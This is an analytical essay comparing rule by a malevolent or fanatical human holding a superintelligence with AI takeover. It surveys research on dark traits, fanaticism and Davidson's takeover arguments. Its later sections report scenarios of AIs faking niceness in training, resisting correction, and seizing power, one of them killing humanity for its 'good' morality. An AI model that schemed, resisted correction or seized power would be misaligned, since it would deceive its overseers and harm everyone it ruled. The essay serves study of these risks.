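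He explains purification as a process that makes someone's beliefs and values more coherent. He says this is very good if those values are good on the whole, and very bad if they are bad on the whole. A ruler who mostly wanted others to suffer could therefore become more consistently cruel as he reflected. When a critic in the debate doubted that rulers would pursue moral progress, Herd answered that he didn't need anyone's values to change, because the average person's values would already produce good results. This argument is simpler, but it gives no reason to hope that a bad ruler will get better.

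The critic thought that extreme comfort leads to complacency, and that people usually improve because hardship forces them to. The critic compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no challenge unless he requests one, and who is therefore unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. A ruler who lives for centuries has many chances to ask the AI for moral guidance, which supports Herd's argument. But the critic pointed out that he also has many chances to ask for something that stops him from ever seeking that guidance.

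The extra time may not help, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the ruler had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of asking for guidance, he would have about a 97% chance of asking within a hundred years. But if he also had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making a request that closes his mind for good, such as ordering the AI never to contradict him, the chance that he would ask for guidance first would be only about 1 in 11, however long he lives.

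Herd's argument depends on the AI being an honest adviser. He expects the ruler to hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and to ask the AI whether they have a point. The ruler could tell it to soften its answers, but he would remember doing so, which would make it harder to fool himself than in ordinary self-deception. cousin_it thinks the ruler would never accept such an adviser. He cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict how the government uses it. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders gather flatterers, persist in bad decisions and may well order an AI to flatter them.

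An honest AI adviser could still lead the ruler to almost any worldview. Herd expects most people to end up with roughly libertarian utilitarianism, promoting other people's welfare and freedom while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. The critic found this far too specific. An AI could just as truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology, so the result might depend on the outlook of the company that trained the AI.

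Commenters on *Alignment to Evil* raised a more basic problem, that a ruler with a superintelligence may not remain psychologically human. He might merge his mind with the machine, or remove his human tendency to change his values when he hears a good argument. His concern for others might also shrink, since someone who can do anything to anyone may come to treat people like dolls. A defender of the optimistic view replied that changes drastic enough to stop a ruler's concern from growing might also stop it from shrinking. The sceptic expected these changes to be chaotic and thought few of the possible results would be acceptable.

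The defender and the sceptic came closer to agreement about rulers who start out fairly good. The defender argued that a decent person would take care not to become someone who would horrify their present self. The sceptic accepted that things would probably turn out fine if human flourishing was a high priority for such a ruler and the ruler didn't lose control or go mad. They still disagreed about whether centuries of power could reform a tyrant.

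The sceptic noted that the ruler would have to keep people alive long enough to benefit from his concern, and most of his subjects might not survive that long. Suppose he has most of humanity killed in his first year and regrets it two centuries later. He could then fill the galaxy with happy people, and his reign might score well on total welfare, but it would still have been a catastrophe for nearly everyone alive when it began. Herd allows for rough transitions of this kind because he is mainly trying to predict the long-run outcome.

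### One ruler or many

Herd prefers a single ruler to a world in which most people have AI powerful enough to invent new weapons or build still better AI, though he doesn't claim that a single ruler is safe. He compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If enough people have one, somebody will use it, and preventing this would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway.

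cousin_it answers that defences improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure, and the authorities will have stronger AI than either of them. He adds that the famines that killed many millions in India under British rule stopped at independence, when power passed to the people whom it affected. A commenter objected that cousin_it was betting on defence winning against every weapon that anyone ever invents. cousin_it admitted that some future device might defeat all defences, but considered the danger from an overlord much more certain.

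Herd's choice also depends on the danger of unaligned machines, and he says he would be undecided without it. He says that spreading advanced AI widely gives more people the chance to build a superintelligence that nobody controls. He later remarked that his points and cousin_it's were mostly compatible, since cousin_it was arguing against putting an elite in charge and he was arguing against giving everyone an AI capable of takeover. Both would prefer that nobody build such powerful AI, or that its developers make it follow human morality instead of any one person's orders.

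## The case that a cruel or fanatical ruler could be worse than extinction

A paperclip maximiser that kills everyone also ends human suffering. A human ruler would be worse only if he kept victims alive, or created new ones, and made their lives so bad that their suffering outweighed any good elsewhere under his rule.

Herd points out that an all-powerful ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous, but the same is true of being cruel. A lot therefore depends on how many people want others to suffer for its own sake, and how likely they are to gain control of a superintelligence. Writers who worry about this have concentrated on malevolent rulers, who are cruel by temperament, and fanatical rulers, whose principles lead them to cruelty.

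### Four dark traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people with advanced technology could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. They describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists group together as the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with no interest in morality and a fixation on power or wealth.
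- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a constant need for admiration and little empathy.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt, and often leads to violence or crime.
- Sadism is pleasure in causing other people pain.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Moshagen and colleagues (2018) proposed that a single "Dark Factor" underlies them all, much as general intelligence underlies different mental skills. Mild forms are common, but Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for the far end of the range, where someone might enjoy watching torture or kill old friends to consolidate power.

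Sadism matters most for the comparison with extinction, because a sadist has a reason to keep people alive so that they can suffer. A narcissist wants admirers and a Machiavellian wants control, and either could get what he wants without anyone being in pain. A callous psychopath might let people suffer because he doesn't care about them.

Estimates of how common these traits are depend heavily on the test. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples from Western countries, covering 11,497 adults, and estimated the rate of psychopathy at 4.5%. The rate fell to 1.2% when they used only a clinical checklist that weights criminal behaviour heavily. Trull and colleagues (2010) found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2% of 43,093 American adults, requiring five of nine symptoms, with at least one disrupting the person's work or social life. Winsper and colleagues (2020) combined several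 studies, applying stricter criteria to Trull's data, and estimated the rate at 1.9%.

These diagnoses don't show how many people want others to suffer. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor, which includes more direct questions about this. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would receive two, and about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

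Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire has no consequences, and a respondent might take "some people" to mean a single person, such as a violent ex-husband. The 17% figure is therefore compatible with Herd's guess that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most sentient beings. But even selective cruelty is dangerous in a head of state, who may come to have millions of enemies.

### How such people reach power

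Malevolent people are a greater danger if they often gain power, and there are several reasons to expect that they do. Althaus and Baumann point out that narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power or fame, so people with these traits try harder to get them. In unstable countries, politicians who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals also tend to lose to those who aren't. Narcissists often make an excellent first impression too, though people may tire of them later.

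Some dark traits make it harder to gain power. Impulsive psychopaths, for example, are more likely to end up in prison than in high office. According to Althaus and Baumann, the most dangerous people are callous and manipulative but have good self-control. Psychologists know least about these people, since doctors and courts mostly see those who can't cope or who get caught.

The available measurements fit this account, but they are weak. Sanz-García and colleagues found that the rate of psychopathy in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, was 12.9%, almost three times the overall rate. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-item questionnaire on the Dark Factor. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale than German students had. Both results rely largely on self-reports, and students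 don't represent the general public well.

Even a modest advantage in promotion can make malevolent people much more common at the top. As an invented example, suppose 1 person in 100 is dangerously malevolent, and each of four rounds of promotion doubles the ratio of malevolent people to others. The ratio rises from 1:99 to 16:99, so about 14% of those at the top are malevolent. Althaus and Baumann note that hereditary monarchy or a lottery would avoid this effect, since malevolent people would be no more common among rulers than in the population.

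One commenter in the online debate would rather see humanity destroyed by a paperclip-making AI than have an AI aligned to the present elite. The figures don't justify such a broad preference. Even if one manager in eight is a psychopath, most are not, and callousness alone doesn't make someone want to hurt people. The preference is easier to defend if the elite has fought its way to absolute power in a violent state, or if a single sadist in control would do more harm than many decent rulers would do good.

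People often fail to recognise malevolence before handing someone power. Churchill later remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann would like psychologists to develop tests for malevolence that a clever liar couldn't cheat, perhaps by using brain scans, and hope these could one day work like a security clearance. No such test exists yet, and governments could abuse the idea by branding their opponents as psychopaths.

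The same problem arises if the superintelligence is an enhanced person, since tsvibt's plan for human enhancement includes no screening. Althaus and Baumann think that extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would pose risks greater than any plausible benefit. If parents ever select embryos for intelligence, Althaus and Baumann want them to be able to reject embryos with the highest genetic risk of dark traits, say the top 1%. They don't recommend campaigning for this now, partly because a dictatorship could use the same method to breed out rebelliousness.

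### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann base their historical argument mainly on three dictators. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, he loved the film and watched it again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and would imitate what the victims went through.

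These details are better evidence of a ruler's motives than the number of people he killed. Hitler might have wanted the plotters dead for his own safety, and a terrible death might have deterred others. But watching the film repeatedly would not have made him safer. If the accounts are true, he enjoyed their suffering for its own sake, and more security or wealth would not have removed that motive.

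Althaus and Baumann draw only cautious conclusions from such cases. The personality of someone long dead is hard to judge, and historians and journalists may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Nobody has yet done a rigorous study comparing the characters of many rulers with the harm that happened under them.

Circumstances could also explain much of what these men did. All three came to power in countries weakened by war or political breakdown, and each led a movement that already accepted violence. Power itself may have made them worse. Althaus and Baumann concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. They chose to write about personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability.

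Althaus and Baumann still think character makes a difference. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Lee Kuan Yew and Atatürk also rose within fairly autocratic systems, and they adopted policies that Althaus and Baumann consider relatively beneficial. These comparisons are some evidence, but they don't isolate character, since Khrushchev also inherited a different country than Stalin did. Studies of murder provide separate evidence that character matters. Social conditions affect how many murders a country has, but psychopathy also strongly predicts who commits them.

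The objection from circumstances is weaker when the ruler controls a superintelligence. Parliaments, courts, rival generals and empty treasuries affect what a dictator does because he can't ignore them. The fewer such limits he faces, the more the outcome depends on what he wants. Herd finds this reassuring, but it is alarming if the ruler is malevolent.

### What makes someone a fanatic

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on people who do terrible things because they believe they are right, argues that fanatics are most dangerous when they combine certainty, hatred of outsiders and readiness to use any means. A Nazi who treated his beliefs as open to evidence might change his mind, and a bigot who would never use force does less damage. Martin Luther King had radical convictions for his time, but he listened to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected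 violence.

Fanatics don't have to be malevolent. Their leaders almost always have strong dark traits, but their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and some will die for the cause. A test for psychopathy would miss many of these followers. Fanatics may also be harder to satisfy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most malevolent people have self-centred desires, so others could placate them through trade, and that a galaxy or two would probably satisfy most selfish people. Someone who believes that evil must be punished wherever it exists has no obvious reason to accept such a limit.

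The essay examines 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, and the essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of them. These eight include the Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war that killed over 20 million people, and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, the essay attributes Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

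They also sorted the largest episodes, which together killed 253 million people, by the type of regime and the motives of the killers.

| Group | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any type of regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes that were not totalitarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

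The first row overlaps with the others, because totalitarian regimes with fanatical aims caused 138 million of the deaths. The paper argues that fanaticism is usually the deeper cause, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views for years before they built their regimes.

These totals depend on many judgement calls. The list splits the Second World War into three entries and includes deaths from hunger and disease in some nineteenth-century cases where the records are poor. It leaves out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which Althaus and Baumann include among his atrocities, because its roughly 30 million deaths seem to have come from absurd theories about farming and not from a wish to kill. That exclusion matters for the debate with Herd, who blames much of the suffering under past dictators on incompetence and ignorance. A superintelligence could have told Mao that his farming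 methods would fail, but most of the 174 million deaths came from deliberate violence, which better farming advice would not have prevented.

A death toll is still a poor measure of whether a ruler would be worse than extinction. A fanatic who kills everyone he hates and then fills the galaxy with contented believers has committed a monstrous crime, but his universe may contain far more happiness than suffering. The paper counts deaths because they are easier to measure, but acknowledges that torture is plausibly more relevant to the risk of vast suffering. North Korea is a closer example of that danger. Its government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, few by the standards of the worst regimes, but it keeps most of the country's 26 million people in misery.

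### How many fanatics there are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people alive today, or 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. It uses support for ideological violence as the main sign of fanaticism, because someone who endorses such violence has usually decided that the victims deserve it. The paper reaches its total by adding up estimates for four groups and allowing for overlap.

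| Group | Estimated fanatics |
|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million |
| Radical Muslims | about 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million |
| Radical communists and other left-wing extremists | 5–50 million |

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. The row for Muslims is based largely on a 2013 survey of 39 countries, which gives an estimate of about 350 million people who support the death penalty for leaving Islam. The row for Christians is based on a survey in which about 20% of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over society. Many people could agree with that without wanting to hurt anyone. The range for ethno-nationalists is wide because there is hardly any good data on them.

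Most of the surveys are also 10 to 20 years old, and the authors call their total highly uncertain. The total is better evidence that brutal views are widespread than that a billion people would act on them. Probably few of the people counted want eternal torture, so the total is far too broad to estimate how many would make a superintelligence inflict it.

### Belief in deserved suffering

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good in itself even if it deters nobody. Most people have some such intuitions, but they usually apply them to a small number of serious criminals and want the punishment to end. A fanatic may accept neither limit. If he believes that everyone who rejects his doctrine is evil, he may want to punish billions of people, and if he believes they can never be redeemed, he may want to punish them forever.

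*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports the survey that startled tetraspace. The survey covered 3,082 adults in six countries, and the analysis used the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. One question was whether people should create a hell to punish everyone evil if none existed. To count as a worrying case, a respondent had to agree, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

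The figures for the first three countries are similar partly because of how the researchers combined the questions. The similarity had made one of tetraspace's readers suspect a joke. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating a hell, compared with 18–20% in the United States and Britain, but only about a fifth of the Pakistanis who agreed also met the other two conditions. Shared joking is therefore a less convincing explanation. However, only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the initial checks, and many of those who passed still gave inconsistent answers. The researchers suspect that some people treated the question mostly as a chance to express disapproval of evil.

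Agreement with creating a hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). So this view is more common among sadists and fanatics, but many people who express it are neither.

People who endorse creating a hell in a survey rarely try to build one, because the work would be difficult and horrible. An obedient superintelligence might remove that obstacle. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that carrying out a wish could become as quick and abstract as answering a survey question. The crew that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. A ruler who only had to state a preference could cause terrible harm with one he had barely thought about.

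### From belief to orders

A ruler might try to make his religion's account of the afterlife come true. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares this to the jihadist group ISIS wasting resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy placed a final battle there. According to the paper, no serious theologian is known to have advocated building a hell, and most believers would consider it blasphemy to take over God's role as judge. The danger would come from a ruler who misunderstands his religion, or who uses it to justify cruelty he already enjoys.

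A superintelligence might make people suffer even if the ruler never ordered it to. Today's chatbots tend to flatter their users and confirm their beliefs. A superintelligence with an extreme form of this fault might try to make the world match the ruler's expectations. If he expects paradise to include a view of the damned, it might create people to suffer where he can see them.

A ruler with no religion could do the same to "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries". The paper also describes a purity spiral, in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty. Anyone who proposes a quick execution looks soft next to someone who proposes torture. Once the original enemies are gone, the movement widens its definition of an enemy so there is always someone left to punish. The French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution partly followed this pattern, though the paper calls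 a version lasting forever far-fetched.

A ruler whose doctrine treats outsiders as worthless could cause them vast suffering without wishing to punish them. Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731 carried out experiments in which the subjects were certain to suffer terribly and die. A future regime might run conscious digital minds as workers and put them through agony if that made them slightly more productive. Herd's argument doesn't apply to these victims, because a ruler who gives their welfare no weight has no reason to give up even a tiny saving to spare them.

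Herd would reply that abundance removes the usual reasons for cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that practical purposes, such as extracting confessions and frightening people into obedience, played a key role in past camps and prisons. But it argues that the torture in Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and Khmer Rouge prisons often went beyond what those purposes required, which suggests that the people in charge also thought the victims deserved it.

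This is an impression from history, and nobody can say how much of the cruelty was surplus. Some of it may have come from guards whom a ruler with machines wouldn't employ. Abundance would probably prevent atrocities motivated by greed, like those in the Congo. It would do much less for people whose suffering is itself the ruler's aim, because wealth only makes that aim easier to achieve. Imitated suffering might not satisfy him either. Experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether their victim is really in pain, and someone who believes in just punishment wouldn't accept an actor in place of the guilty person.

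### What a superintelligence would remove

Every tyrant so far has needed people to arrest, guard and torture his victims. Some of those people shirked, took bribes or looked away, and all of them had to eat and sleep. Machines doing the same work would have none of these weaknesses. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that a single fanatic with such machines could do enormous harm without first winning over a party or an army.

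Tyrants also die. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and milder leaders eventually followed both. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AI and the ability to upload his mind to a computer. He could then rule indefinitely, with nobody left who could restrain his sadism.

The most important change for victims may be that they could no longer escape. People fled Nazi Germany until the regime closed the exits, and North Korea still stops its citizens from leaving. Foreign armies rescued some of those who couldn't get out, as when they brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but a regime with a superintelligence might be too strong to invade. Death has always limited what a torturer could do to one person, but a machine that could repair bodies or copy minds could keep someone alive for as long as the ruler wanted. It could also create new victims, so their number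 would no longer depend on how many enemies the ruler had.

No ruler in history has been worse than extinction, because even the worst regimes held limited territory for a limited time, and the rest of humanity outlived them. A superintelligence could remove both limits, so the worst human ruler could be worse than a paperclip maximiser.

### Whether fanatics could get one

Fanatics have serious weaknesses in any competition to build advanced AI. They reject evidence that contradicts their doctrine. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime distrusted "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists it drove out helped its enemies. Fanatics also find it hard to form alliances, since communists, religious fundamentalists and rival nationalists tend to regard one another as mortal enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies only three authoritarian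 states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. The authors think such regimes would find it nearly impossible to catch up with the leading AI companies.

These are good reasons to think fanatics probably won't build the first superintelligence, but they might steal one. Past fanatics also learned to think clearly about weapons while staying dogmatic about everything else, which is how the Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Weak coalitions can also last long enough to do great damage. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

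Fanatics could also take over a country that already has the technology. Most fanatics who have ruled a state, including Lenin and Mao, came to power through a coup or revolution, and the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. The authors think that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but that the results would be far worse if they succeeded.

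Poor reasoning would be less of a handicap once they had the machine, because it could do the reasoning for them. A regime that forced its AI to believe the official doctrine might fall behind rivals whose AIs were free to seek the truth. But its AI might also learn to repeat the doctrine to its masters and reason normally when it designed weapons. (Whether a fanatic would change his own mind after long reflection is a separate question.)

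The future could be worse than extinction even if fanatics controlled only part of it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says fanatics are more likely to die out than to conquer the world, but it also describes a future in which they permanently hold a small share of space. Their neighbours might be unable to invade, or might decide that what happens there is not their concern. One per cent of the Milky Way is at least a billion stars, enough room for far more victims than have ever lived on Earth.

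## The case that an AI's values may be no worse than a ruler's

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson doubts that a human who seized power would rule better than an unaligned AI that did, partly because the AI would probably have no wish to punish anyone. He also argues that developers reward AI for decency more consistently than evolution rewarded people, and that an AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person in the same position. He accepts that an AI that takes over is probably worse than the average AI, but says a human who takes over is probably worse than the average human too. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. Forethought published this as a rough research note to prompt discussion, and many of the best objections are in readers' replies on LessWrong.

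### What training rewards

People fall far short of their own moral standards, and Davidson thinks this is because selfishness has been so well rewarded. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and cruelty was often an advantage too. People also learn bad behaviour within their own lifetimes, as when a child successfully blames a broken window on his brother and learns that lying works. Society punishes a good deal of bad behaviour, and Davidson believes this has made people nicer, but some goes unpunished because nobody can read another person's thoughts or watch them all day.

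Developers have much more control over an AI than parents have over a child. They first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, which includes plenty of selfishness and malice. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Developers can monitor the model's behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's, and they can repeat the training in kindness as often as they like. They may reward some bad behaviour by mistake, but Davidson thinks the amount of reward for good behaviour exceeds anything in human evolution or upbringing.

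Dog breeding is a closer parallel to AI training than natural selection is, because a breeder deliberately keeps the gentlest puppies. But an advanced AI, unlike a puppy, might know what its developers want. In the January 2025 version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson wrote that developers only ever reward AIs for "being" nice and helpful, but by May he had changed "being" to "appearing".

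One critic on LessWrong based an objection on that difference. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and knows it is in training. It will behave perfectly until it has a chance to take over, because its developers would change it if it behaved badly. An AI that cares about people will behave just as well in training. Both earn the highest reward, so the reward can't turn the first into the second, and the developers can't tell from it which one they have. The critic therefore expects any AI capable of takeover to have more or less random goals.

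This objection applies in full only once an AI can plan that far ahead. If it already has decent goals by then, the same ability would help it protect them. Davidson hopes that developers can instill such goals in time by bootstrapping, or using AI systems they already trust to supervise slightly more capable ones. Another reader thought it quite unlikely that anyone could detect selfishness in a superhuman AI.

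Chatbots may also behave well because they have little to gain from behaving badly. A model that shares money fairly in a laboratory game has no use for the money. One reader compared AI companies to restaurant chains, which often give better service than a single owner does because they have more reputation to lose. AI companies have the same reason to keep their models polite, which may explain why an AI treats customers well today. That reason would not apply to an AI that had taken over the world, because it would have no customers to lose.

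Readers also disagreed about whether a kind chatbot is kind or only plays a kind character. One pointed out that the same model will play a villain if the user asks. Another replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that character. But no AI has yet controlled the world, so good behaviour in ordinary conversations may be a poor guide to what it would do if it did.

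Even a superintelligence that sincerely wanted to be nice might decide that life is mostly suffering and that we would be better off not existing, or that people should live locked in a safe place and drugged into bliss. The reader who imagined these outcomes didn't consider them very realistic, but thought nobody knows how such a mind would understand "being nice".

### Training on automated tasks

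Davidson has his own doubts about the training argument. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects future systems to train largely in automated environments, where they play games, write software or do AI research and a program scores the results. These scores reward whatever makes an AI productive. Such an AI might develop a liking for well-organised code and an aversion to doing more than the task requires or to seeing that it is running late. If it pursued these drives across the galaxy, it could do an enormous amount of work that benefits nobody.

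A final round of training in kindness might help, but Davidson isn't sure it would outweigh so much automated training. He also expects the amount of kindness training to vary by industry. An AI that works in counselling, education or sales would get a lot, while one that works in engineering, logistics or research might get very little. This counts against his case, because an AI that does AI research may be one of the least kind and may also have the best opportunity to seize power, since it may work closest to the code and computers it would need.

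Davidson suggests that developers could train a software-writing AI inside a virtual company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grade how it treated them as well as whether its code worked. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to create a good future if it did take over.

*Foom & Doom 2* is much more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. It argues that today's models are easy to make helpful and honest because they learned by imitating people. It expects future AI to learn its behaviour from reward instead, and to treat people like any other complex mechanism in its surroundings, as something to manipulate and exploit. Developers also have to write the reward function in code, and the AI may pursue exactly what the code specifies, without the common sense a person would apply to an instruction in words.

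A commenter on Davidson's note made a similar but milder prediction. The commenter thought Davidson would probably be right if developers stuck to imitation with a little RLHF, but expected far more training on outcomes, of the kind OpenAI used for its o1 model. Davidson asked whether this would make a takeover worse or only more likely, and the commenter said both. Another reader defended the note, arguing that training data would still shape an AI's values more than the learning method would, so developers could add text about human values to the pretraining data. The reader didn't think anyone was doing this on a large scale.

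Human feedback may not prevent a takeover either. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* argues that a takeover is the likely result if companies race to train ever more powerful models this way. Davidson's argument is compatible with that, because he never claims that well-meaning AIs won't seek power. An AI that cares about human welfare might seek power to improve it.

### Goals nobody intended

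Davidson also doubts that an AI would care about anything truly alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that both people and machines pick up, so an AI's goals should at least make sense to us. A critic called this fundamentally mistaken. Under reinforcement learning, AI systems routinely learn goals their developers never intended, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers, because the pictures of tumours tended to include a ruler.

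Another reader noticed that this example doesn't quite contradict Davidson. A ruler is an ordinary human concept, so the system had learned the wrong goal but not an alien one. The critic accepted the distinction but expected the unintended goals of more complex systems to be harder to express in human terms, and admitted that this was only an intuition. Some indirect evidence supports it. Researchers have tried replacing part of a neural network with a module built to match their plain-language description of it, and this often doesn't work because the description missed something the part was doing.

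But a goal we can understand may still be worthless. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a while, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways nobody would have allowed. We understand revenue, but a universe devoted to it could still be about as bad as an empty one. So Davidson also has to show that the AI's goals would be broadly good. He thinks they would be, because he expects people to try hard to make them so and largely succeed.

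How close they have to come to succeeding depends on how hard the AI optimises for its goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that alien motives are a problem in a system that optimises the long-term future extremely hard, but so are flawed human-like motives, perhaps even when the flaws are minor. Its author hopes to avoid building such systems. An AI that has taken over the world may well be such a system, and so may a superintelligence that carries out a dictator's every wish.

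Values can also change as a mind learns more. Davidson imagines people a thousand years ago saying that only God was good, though they also loved friendship, stories and food. Science and philosophy later undermined much of what they would have said. An AI's values might change in a similar way and come to seem alien to us. He thinks critics give this possibility too much weight, because human values would also keep changing if people stayed in control.

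### Selection with numbers

Davidson first assumed that a mind would seize power if its values were bad enough, then decided that the threshold should instead be a lack of respect for cooperation and the law. An example with invented numbers shows how much this correction matters. Each mind gets a score for how good a future it would create. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. AI scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so AIs are better on average but much harder to predict.

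Suppose first that every mind with a score below −1 seizes power, and no other mind does. About 16% of humans and 23% of AIs would then seize power, with average scores of −1.53 and −2.16 respectively. AIs have the better average overall, but those that seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, because AI scores are more widely spread and more of them fall far below −1.

Now suppose that seizing power depends on a separate trait, respect for limits, which covers obeying the law, accepting correction and leaving other people's property alone. Suppose also that this trait has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both humans and AIs, and that those who score below −1 seize power. Their average score for respect for limits is −1.53. Their average score for values is the original mean plus the product of −1.53, the standard deviation of values, and the correlation between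 values and respect for limits. If the correlation is 0.7 in humans, the humans who seize power average 0 + 0.7 × 1 × −1.53, or −1.07, for values. If it is 0.3 in AIs, the AIs that seize power average 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 × −1.53, or −0.42, which is again better than the human average.

| Who seizes power | Average values of those humans | Average values of those AIs |
|---|---|---|
| A random mind | 0 | 0.5 |
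| Minds with values below −1 | −1.53 | −2.16 |
| Minds with respect for limits below −1 (correlation 0.7 in humans, 0.3 in AIs) | −1.07 | −0.42 |
| The same, but with a correlation of 0.7 in both | −1.07 | −1.64 |
| The same, but with 0.7 in humans and −0.3 in AIs | −1.07 | 1.42 |

With these starting averages, the answer depends on the two correlations. If the human correlation stays at 0.7 and the AI correlation rises above about 0.51, AIs that seize power are worse than humans who seize it.

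Callous people also tend to break rules, which is some reason to expect a high correlation between the two traits in humans. But the correlation needn't be extreme. An idealist might seize power to end a war, and a fanatic's followers may think the law stands in the way of something better.

For AIs, the correlation depends on why training fails. Some researchers think that corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or switch off an AI, is unnatural for any mind that pursues goals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody interferes. If they are right, developers could succeed in teaching kindness but fail to teach corrigibility, and the correlation would be low. But if their methods only teach an AI to look good, developers will fail at both, and an AI that rejects correction will probably have bad values.

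The correlation could even be negative. One reader described an AI with a simple and attractive morality, which dislikes suffering and values consciousness and truth. The reader thought such an AI should favour a takeover if it could manage one easily, and perhaps then kill all or much of humanity. If good values lead AIs to seize power, the AIs that seize it will have better values than the average AI. But in this example the AI might kill the people it would otherwise rule, and they might reasonably doubt that a morality with this result is a good one.

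A critic who expects almost any AI capable of takeover to have bad goals would think the mean of 0.5 is far too high. With a mean of −0.5 and the same correlation of 0.3, AIs that seize power average −1.42, worse than the humans' −1.07. Selection among humans could also be stronger, since very few people ever try to take over the world. If the line for humans is at −2 instead of −1, only about one person in 44 falls below it, and those people average −1.66.

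The spread in human values also reflects actual differences between people, so a struggle for power can select the worst of them. The spread in AI values is mostly our ignorance about systems that nobody has built. A company might run a million copies of one model, all with nearly the same values, so selection among them would make very little difference. If the copies took over, we would mainly learn which kind of model the company had built.

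Whether an AI or a person tries to seize power depends on opportunity as well as character. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, and the same is usually true of people. One reader of Davidson's note thought that if a company failed to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, the people most likely to steal them would be those willing and able to break into a large company or a government. The reader expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If security were good, the reader expected much better people to end up in control, while the AIs that took over would still be ones willing to scheme against humans.

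### Cruelty and indifference

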